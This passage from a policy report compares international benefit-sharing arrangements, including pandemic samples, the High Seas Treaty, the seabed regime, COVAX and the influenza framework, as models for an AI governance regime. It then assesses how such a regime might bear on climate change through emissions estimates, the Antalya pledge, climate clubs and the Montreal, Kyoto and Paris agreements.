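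The main dispute is about when a company's duty to share begins. African governments want countries or regions to keep control of their samples and data, and want manufacturers to sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before getting access to them. The European Union prefers to connect existing laboratories and databases, with different rules for different users. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that the EU worries strict contracts from the earliest stage of research would slow science, burden small companies and encourage people to bypass the system.

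In *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, Cullinan says the EU opposes standard contracts. Buder's account suggests a narrower disagreement. Both sides propose binding contracts, but more than 80 countries, mostly developing ones, want to agree the full wording now, while others would set minimum terms and let the WHO negotiate the rest with each company.

The Zika case supports the EU's concern about people going around the system. But developing countries remember that rich countries promised solidarity in 2020 and then bought most of the early vaccine. Algeria, speaking for the African group, said that a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not earn the trust of those who supply the samples. Governments can therefore agree to share and still argue for years about the order of steps, much as the United States and the Soviet Union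 did over the Baruch Plan.

### The High Seas Treaty

The 2023 High Seas Treaty covers the waters and seabed outside national jurisdiction. It includes rules for marine genetic resources, meaning genetic material from sea life that could be useful in medicines, cosmetics or industrial enzymes. Unlike the influenza framework, the treaty explicitly includes sequence data. Researchers must notify a shared information service before they collect samples, and each batch gets an identifier that makes later uses easier to trace. Researchers must also put samples and data in collections and databases that others can use.

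Besides its share of the treaty's budget, each developed member pays half that amount into a special fund every year. This arrangement lasts until members agree on payments tied more closely to profits, such as a percentage of sales or a fee when a product reaches a certain stage.

The treaty took effect on 17 January 2026 and had 100 parties by September, according to High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026). The United States has signed it but not ratified it. Members will hold their first conference in January 2027, when they are due to settle the treaty's institutions and operating rules. The formula has not raised any money yet because members have not adopted the budget it depends on.

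The fund will probably be small even then. The formula's advantage is that developed countries owe money before any drug succeeds, and poorer countries do not have to prove which sample a drug came from. The seabed convention's percentages would have raised much more from a working mine, but nothing until one opened.

### Why some promises produced more than others

The table compares four features that could help explain the results.

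| Arrangement | Terms set before the value appeared | Something recipients could withhold | Automatic payment | Supply outside one state's control | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep seabed | Yes, but states removed the rates in 1994 | Little beyond legal approval | Rates not set | No, the United States issues its own licences | No royalties |
| Influenza framework | Yes | Virus samples, though not sequences | Yes | Several manufacturers, but governments could block exports | $350 million paid, vaccine share untested |
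| COVAX | No, rich countries had already placed orders | No | No, it relied on donors | No, it depended heavily on India | Under half of the 2021 target, nearly 2 billion doses in the end |
| High Seas Treaty | Yes for the temporary formula | Little, since many countries can collect samples | Yes, once members adopt a budget | Yes | No money yet |

Setting terms early helps only if the states that control the technology keep accepting them. In 1982 poorer countries won generous terms, but they could not mine without the countries that refused to sign. The influenza charge was easier to accept because it is small, at $28 million a year, or less than 1% of what companies earn from influenza vaccines.

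A modest obligation may therefore deliver more than a generous one. If a 20% share of future income had a 10% chance of surviving until the income arrived, it would be worth 2% of that income on average. A 3% share with a 90% chance would be worth 2.7%.

Four cases are too few to show which feature matters most. The influenza framework has the best record, but it requires little money from companies and has not yet been tested in a pandemic. COVAX had to act within months, while the seabed negotiators had decades.

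### What poorer countries have in AI

The strongest bargaining tool of countries that are not at the AI frontier is probably their consent to a regime. Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* predicts that many of them will join only if they receive a share of the benefits. A regime would need their cooperation because a developer could hide a data centre in any country that did not admit inspectors. But a country that cannot obtain advanced chips poses little threat, so at present its refusal would matter little. If developers came to need fewer chips to build dangerous AI, more countries could host such projects. That would make the world less safe, but it would also give these countries more bargaining power.

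Data gives a country less bargaining power than virus samples do. Developers have already copied much of what people have put online, and a country cannot take it back, just as it cannot recall a published virus sequence. It can still withhold new hospital records or recordings of a local language. But a vaccine maker needs the right strain, whereas an AI company can leave a small language out of its product and lose few customers. Access to a large market, such as India's, is harder to replace. Smaller countries would have to negotiate together, as the 80 or so governments behind the draft pandemic contracts have done.

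No company has yet made profits on the scale that the Windfall Clause was written for, so there is still time to set terms before the largest gains appear. But poorer countries cannot set those terms alone. If the United States stayed outside the regime, it could license its companies to build AI without any duty to share, much as it has started to do with seabed mining.

The influenza charge suggests how a regime could create an automatic payment from AI companies to poorer countries, which does not yet exist. Companies pay the influenza charge because they use a laboratory network that would be hard to replace. AI companies might similarly need a regime's inspectors to certify their models before they could sell them in member countries. If the inspectors cost $2 billion a year, a charge equal to half of that would raise $1 billion in its first year, enough to start the UN's proposed AI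 fund. A company could avoid the charge only by giving up those markets, so the charge would work better if more large economies joined.

Most poorer countries also lack a supply of AI that no single state can cut off. Most of the largest AI supercomputers are in the United States, and a contract with an American cloud company depends on the US government's permission, much as COVAX's contract with the Serum Institute depended on the Indian government's. Open models that a country has already downloaded are harder to cut off, but the country still needs computers to run them.

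A regime could reserve computing power for poorer countries in several places at once, so that if one government blocked access, users would lose only the part on its territory. It could ask cloud companies for a percentage of the capacity they already run, instead of promising time on data centres not yet built. The companies would give up computing they could otherwise sell, so they are more likely to agree to a small percentage while they still need the regime's approval.

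## Could the regime help with climate change?

An AI regime could help with climate change by spreading AI tools that cut emissions, by freeing up money or building trust for climate cooperation, or by making some of AI's benefits depend on climate commitments. The tools could cut more emissions than AI's data centres produce, but most of them do not need a regime. Less rivalry between countries would remove only some of the obstacles to climate cooperation. Tying AI's benefits to climate commitments would give negotiators more to bargain with, but it would also give some governments another reason to reject the regime.

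### How much AI could save

The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *AI and climate change* estimates that widespread use of existing AI tools could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035. That is 4% of the 35 billion tonnes the world emitted from burning fuel in 2024. For example, software that controls heating and cooling can save about 10% of a building's energy, and better routes and driving can save 5–10% in transport. The estimate excludes any discoveries that AI might lead to before 2035. But the IEA sees "no momentum" that would ensure widespread use, because many companies lack the data, equipment and skills.

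The economist Nicholas Stern, who led the British government's 2006 review of climate change, is more optimistic. Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, estimate that AI could save 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year by 2035 in just three sectors:

- **Power:** 1.8 billion tonnes, mainly because better forecasting and grid management would get up to 20% more electricity from the same solar and wind plants.
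- **Meat and dairy:** 0.9 to 3 billion tonnes, because AI would help scientists make plant-based and other substitutes tastier and, in the most ambitious case, as cheap as the originals.
- **Cars and other light vehicles:** 0.5 to 0.6 billion tonnes, mostly from shared journeys.

The food estimate is the least certain. Substitutes would have 8–14% of the market in 2035 without AI's help, and 27–50% in the most ambitious case. If AI did nothing for food, the total would drop to about 2.4 billion tonnes. The power estimate is demanding too, since a wind farm that now averages 30% of its maximum output would have to average 36%. Stern and colleagues also leave out rebound effects, where people use more of something because it has become cheaper or easier. For example, driverless cars might use less fuel per kilometre but draw passengers away from trains.

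### AI's own emissions

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030, or 3% of the world's demand, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The electricity needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But people are giving AI harder tasks, such as making videos or working through long problems, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer.

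The IEA expects data centres to cause about 350 million tonnes of emissions in 2035, twice as much as now. A quarter of the savings it estimates from widespread use of AI would offset those emissions. Stern and colleagues expect an increase of 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes. They assume that data centres use electricity as polluting as the average grid's, although many operators buy renewable power.

Neither comparison includes what AI does for oil and gas companies. A study published in August 2026 found that AI would raise fossil fuel production enough to outweigh its help to renewable energy, as Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil* (2026) reported. Across 64 scenarios, emissions rose by 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes a year, according to Greenberg's *AI Net Climate Impact Could Be More Negative Than We Thought*. If both industries adopted AI at the same rate, renewable energy would need productivity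 gains four to five times larger for emissions to break even. According to Sierra Club's *The Hidden AI Carbon Emissions That Aren’t Being Counted*, this is because fossil fuels still supply far more energy and AI cannot remove many of the obstacles to renewable energy, such as slow permits. Holly Alpine, who co-wrote the study, campaigns against the use of AI to produce oil and gas, so other estimates would be useful.

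| Estimate | What it covers | Change in yearly emissions (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | Existing AI tools, if widely used, in 2035 | −1.4 |
| Stern and colleagues | AI in power, food and light vehicles by 2035 | −3.2 to −5.4 |
| IEA | All data centres in 2035 | +0.35 |
| Stern and colleagues | Increase from data centres and AI | +0.4 to +1.6 |
| August 2026 study | AI in fossil fuel and renewable energy production, net | +0.47 to +1.8 |

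These figures can only be added roughly, because the studies use different methods. But if AI raised emissions from energy production by 0.47 billion tonnes and data centres emitted another 0.35 billion, it would take almost 60% of the IEA's potential savings to offset them. Even all of those savings would not offset 1.8 billion tonnes.

Economic growth caused by AI could also cancel out the energy AI saves. The IEA calculates that this growth could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, while well-documented uses of AI could save about 3% of the energy that consumers use. It expects energy policy and technology to matter much more than this growth.

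Timing also matters, because AI's emissions come first and most of its savings would come later. *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Sterman and Turliuk, 2026) calls this a "carbon debt". Suppose AI adds 0.35 billion tonnes of emissions a year for ten years and then saves 0.7 billion a year. The savings would take five years to offset the earlier emissions, and the climate damage done in the meantime would last much longer. Sterman expects emissions from AI and data centres to warm the world directly by around a tenth of a degree by 2100, according to MIT Sloan.

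Companies' claims about AI and the climate are often poorly supported. A review for several environmental groups found that 26% of such claims cited published academic papers and 36% cited no evidence, according to the Green Web Foundation's *Report exposes Big Tech’s AI climate hoax* (2026).

### Whether these tools need a regime

Most of the tools that the IEA studied could spread without an international agreement on frontier AI. Companies can already profit from many of them. The IEA's *Artificial intelligence* estimates that existing applications could save the electricity industry up to $110 billion a year. A grid operator that lacks sensors or trained staff needs investment and training, which a treaty on frontier models would not provide by itself.

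A regime could reduce emissions by slowing the construction of data centres. Cutting data centres' emissions by 20% in 2035 would save 70 million tonnes. Governments could save as much by achieving 5% of the savings that the IEA estimates AI could bring. They would also need to restrict how oil companies use AI or, more simply, limit fossil fuels themselves. Sterman and Turliuk argue that, without climate policies, rebound effects could reduce or reverse AI's savings. A carbon price would address both problems because it makes every use of fossil fuel more expensive, whether or not AI helped to produce the fuel.

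### The Antalya pledge

Governments have already made one attempt to deal with AI and climate change together. On 16 November 2026, Türkiye and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, launched the Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge at the COP31 climate summit. In a statement that day, ITU (2026) described it as a roadmap with four areas of action. Signatories would:

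1. power and build AI infrastructure sustainably, with more low-emission energy and less waste of energy and water;
2. follow environmental standards when they design or buy AI, and reuse or recycle equipment;
3. support the measurement and reporting of AI's environmental effects; and
4. provide money, computing power, data and training for AI that helps with climate change, especially in developing countries.

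The fourth area is a form of benefit sharing. Its suggested uses include early warnings of disasters, more efficient energy systems and farming that can withstand a changing climate. But according to COP31's text, the pledge's objectives are voluntary and "create no new obligations". The main text includes no sum of money and no target for emissions or electricity. Governments can choose further voluntary commitments from an annex, such as to "progressively require" that AI infrastructure run on low-emission energy.

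The COP31 AI pledge had 90 endorsements at its launch, only nine of them from countries, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). South Korea was the only large user of AI among the nine, and the rest were small. Alibaba was the only big technology company to sign. The United States did not attend the summit because Trump had withdrawn it from the UN climate process. The countries and companies with the most data centres have mostly stayed out, even though joining would require very little of them.

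Signatories can join the pledge until COP32 at the end of 2027, and they will review progress at each yearly summit until 2030. allAfrica's *COP31 Enters Decisive Week As Climate Talks Face Political Test* (2026) reports that the telecommunication agency promised to hold them accountable, but the pledge contains no penalties. The pledge is most likely to help by improving measurement. The agency has published guidelines for measuring AI's full environmental footprint, and if companies reported their energy use in the same way, researchers could narrow the range of estimates in the table.

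### Why less rivalry would not be enough

Climate cooperation often fails even between countries that get on well. Suppose a country bears 10% of the world's climate damage and can cut its emissions for $50 a tonne. Each tonne it cuts prevents $200 of damage worldwide, but only $20 of that is at home. The country loses $30 a tonne by acting, although the world as a whole gains $150. If ten such countries each cut a tonne, each would pay $50 and avoid $200 of damage at home. Yet each would do better still if only the other nine made the cut.

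Better relations can solve part of this problem. Suppose a second country bears 15% of the damage, so a tonne cut anywhere saves it $30. Neither country would pay $40 a tonne alone. If they trusted each other enough to cut together, each tonne would save the pair $50, and both could gain from cuts that cost $40 a tonne. But they would still ignore the 75% of the damage that falls on other countries, so they would reject cuts that cost $60 a tonne and prevented $200 of damage.

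China and the United States produce more than two-fifths of the world's carbon dioxide, so a climate agreement between them would matter. But it would need domestic support, and oil companies, coal miners and drivers may resist immediate losses. A truce over AI would not remove that resistance or change Trump's view that global warming is a hoax.

COP31's pact failed even though the United States was not at the talks. Around 90 countries, including the bloc of least developed countries, rejected it, according to Eco-Business' *COP31 falls short, and not just on fossil fuels*.

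### Has rivalry slowed clean energy or sped it up?

Rivalry between the United States and China has sometimes interrupted climate diplomacy. In November 2014, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced climate targets, which helped lead to the Paris Agreement a year later. In August 2022, China suspended climate talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The talks resumed within months, and in 2023 the two governments promised to cooperate on methane and renewable energy.

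Competition may have helped more with technology. Solar panel prices fell by about 90% during the 2010s, and China now has more than 80% of the world's capacity at each main stage of making them. Concern about Chinese dominance of solar panels and batteries was one reason the United States passed large clean energy subsidies in 2022. China has also used clean technology to build goodwill abroad. Eco-Business' *China courts Global South with climate cooperation push at COP31* reports that China promised developing countries clean energy and training at the summit, though analysts warned that deals between governments do not always benefit local people.

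But most of the fall in solar prices had little to do with rivalry between Washington and Beijing. German subsidies created much of the early demand, and Chinese manufacturers competed fiercely with one another. China also wanted export industries, cleaner air and less imported fuel. Rivalry did not keep the United States investing either. Congress ended many of the 2022 subsidies in 2025, even though competition with China was as strong as ever.

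Rivalry can also make clean technology more expensive through tariffs. Solar panel prices have fallen by roughly 20% each time the total number produced has doubled. Suppose competing subsidies cause one extra doubling, which lowers the price of a $100 panel to $80. A buyer in Kenya saves $20. But if the United States adds a 50% tariff, an American buyer could pay $120. Subsidies without the tariffs would be best for the climate. An AI regime that eased the wider rivalry might reduce both subsidies and tariffs, so it could help or hurt clean energy.

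The money the regime freed up would be more clearly useful, but even generous estimates of a peace dividend come to only about a tenth of the $1.3 trillion climate finance target.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Governments could write climate commitments into the AI regime itself. This is issue linkage, or tying agreement on one subject to concessions on another. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a well-known form of it in *Climate Clubs* in 2015. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would make it costly for countries to stay out and benefit from members' emissions cuts without making their own.

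Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divided the world into 15 regions. Without a tariff, no group that made large emissions cuts was stable, because each member did better by leaving. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few percent was enough to get nearly every region to join. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff was not enough.

An example shows why high prices are so much harder to enforce. Suppose a country sells the club $200 billion of goods a year, so a 3% tariff could cost its exporters up to $6 billion. At a carbon price of $25, the country would cut 50 million tonnes. It would make the cheapest cuts first, so the average cost would be about $12.50 a tonne, or $625 million in all. It would join. At $100, it would cut four times as much at four times the average cost. The bill would be $10 billion, so it would pay the tariff instead. (This ignores the small climate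 benefit the country would get from its own cuts.)

Nordhaus assumed that non-members would not retaliate against the tariffs, and he wanted governments to change trade law to allow them. But even milder measures cause anger. The European Union charges importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods, such as steel and cement, and developing countries complained about that charge at COP31. The G7 group of rich countries set up the Climate Club in 2022, but it does not impose Nordhaus's tariff.

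### Using AI as the reward

An AI coalition could offer chips and advanced models instead of threatening tariffs. Its bargaining power would depend on what other AI a country could use. If the coalition's AI were worth $10 billion a year to a country, and freely available models would give it $8 billion, losing access would cost the country only $2 billion a year. That would be enough to secure the $625 million of cuts in the earlier example, but not the $10 billion of cuts.

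Linkage works best when the parties want different things. In the first half of the table, each agreement fails alone because one side would lose from it, but both sides gain from the package. In the second half, both sides would accept an AI agreement, but adding climate causes it to fail.

| Illustrative gains and losses | Country A | Country B | Do both accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Different priorities** | | | |
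| AI agreement alone | +10 | −4 | No |
| Climate agreement alone | −3 | +8 | No |
| Both together | +7 | +4 | Yes |
| **One country opposes climate action** | | | |
| AI agreement alone | +5 | +5 | Yes |
| Climate agreement alone | −8 | +2 | No |
| Both together | −3 | +7 | No |

The second half is closer to today's situation, with the United States as country A, though the US government currently also opposes a binding AI regime. China is better placed to accept a package because other countries' climate commitments create customers for its solar panels and batteries.

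The collapse of the "Antalya pact" at COP31 is a recent warning about negotiating issues as a package. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that the European Union threatened to walk out unless the pact mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. They write for Third World Network, a campaign group that blames the EU, and they say many developing countries were ready to accept the pact despite its weaknesses. Others blame the countries that kept fossil fuels out of the text. Governments still adopted several decisions that they had negotiated separately, including one on the Adaptation Fund. Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries also backed a target for electricity to provide 35% of the energy that consumers use by 2035, according to Carbon Brief.

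Linking AI access to climate targets would also weaken the regime's own penalties. If a country had already lost access for missing a climate target, the coalition would have little left to threaten it with when it refused a safety inspection. It would be unfair to cut off some countries, too. Malawi, for instance, emits very little, and its farmers might need AI weather forecasts because of other countries' emissions.

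Extra rewards would avoid some of these problems. A coalition could give basic access to every member that accepts inspections, and extra computing power to those that also meet climate commitments. A member that missed a climate target would lose only the extra computing power, so it would still have a reason to let inspectors in.

### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, the most successful environmental treaty, used both penalties and rewards. It required its members to cut their use of CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Members stopped trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, and restricted trade with those countries in some products containing CFCs. A country that made refrigerators for export could therefore lose customers by refusing to join.

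Poorer members had about ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the richer members also agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals. If switching adds $3 million to the cost of a factory's new production line, for example, the fund can pay that $3 million. China and India had refused to join without such help, and both joined soon afterwards. Donors contribute according to a scale based on the one the UN uses for its own budget. Donors agreed to provide $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

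Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, which has ended about 99% of the production and use of the chemicals it controls. In 2022, UN-backed scientists expected the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040. Cheating did happen. Scientists noticed in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC were rising and traced much of the increase to eastern China, where emissions then fell.

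The protocol also had advantages that climate treaties lack. A few companies made most CFCs, and they could earn money from the substitutes. The United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did so, because a thinner ozone layer would cause skin cancer among Americans. By contrast, fossil fuels are part of almost every economy, and most of the benefit of one country's cuts goes to others.

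### Kyoto, Paris and the Green Climate Fund

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding limits for industrial countries but did little to make them join or stay. The United States never ratified it, and Canada left in 2011. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period, but it could avoid this penalty by refusing to take part in that period. The countries that stayed met their targets for 2008 to 2012, helped by the collapse of Soviet-era industry and the financial crisis. Meanwhile, world carbon dioxide emissions rose to about 50% above their 1990 level.

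Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, nearly every country promised to write its own climate plan and report on its progress. They do not have to achieve what they plan, and nobody can punish them if they fail. That made the agreement easy to join and easy to leave, as the United States did in 2020 and again in 2026. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme expected current policies to lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century. That is well below the forecasts from before Paris, though some of the improvement came from cheaper solar panels and batteries.

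Developing countries receive part of their climate money through the Green Climate Fund, which governments created in 2010. Payments to it are voluntary, unlike contributions to the Multilateral Fund. Its first round raised about $10 billion in pledges, including $3 billion from the United States, which had paid only $1 billion when Trump first took office. In 2025 his administration cancelled $4 billion in unpaid American pledges. The Solomon Islands, itself highly vulnerable to climate change, was the first country to announce a contribution at COP31, and allAfrica reports that promises from richer countries were scarce.

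| Agreement | Main duty | Cost of staying outside | Payments to poorer members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Phase out listed chemicals | Restrictions on trade | Agreed contributions for specific costs | About 99% phased out |
| Kyoto Protocol | Industrial countries limit emissions | None | Mainly through the sale of carbon credits | Members met targets while world emissions rose |
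| Paris Agreement | Write a plan and report on it | None | Voluntary, partly through the Green Climate Fund | Warming forecasts fell, but not enough |

### Which treaty an AI regime would resemble

A regime built around chips could copy much of the Montreal Protocol. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* already combines export controls on outsiders with benefits for poorer members, and a fund could pay for the staff and equipment those members need to follow the rules. This design would work best for testing and safety standards, which let companies keep selling AI. Halting frontier development would be much harder, because companies have no substitute for the most powerful AI, whereas they had substitutes for CFCs.

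Two other differences make the comparison less encouraging. Scientists can detect CFCs in the air, but they cannot detect a secret training run that way. The United States led the effort to save the ozone layer, but it now rejects a global AI regime. If other countries went ahead without it, their regime would look more like Kyoto, because members would have real duties but the largest developer would remain outside. The Antalya pledge is closer to Paris but weaker, because signatories do not have to submit a plan.

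A regime that included climate targets would probably end up more like the Paris Agreement, because governments would weaken their promises on both AI and climate to keep every country in. The Montreal Protocol suggests that a narrow treaty can do more for the climate than a broad one. It phased out CFCs to protect the ozone layer, but they are also powerful greenhouse gases. In 2007, the atmospheric scientist Guus Velders and colleagues found that the phase-out had protected the climate far more than Kyoto's first targets would, even if every country met them.

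An AI regime could have a smaller side benefit of this kind, because inspectors who track chips and measure data centres' power use would collect most of the information needed to estimate the centres' emissions. For example, a site with 100,000 chips that used 100 megawatts all year would emit about 350,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. Members could agree to publish yearly totals for each country, so that rivals would not learn how any one site operates. Members would then have to make the measurements that the Antalya pledge only encourages, but none would have to accept a climate target.
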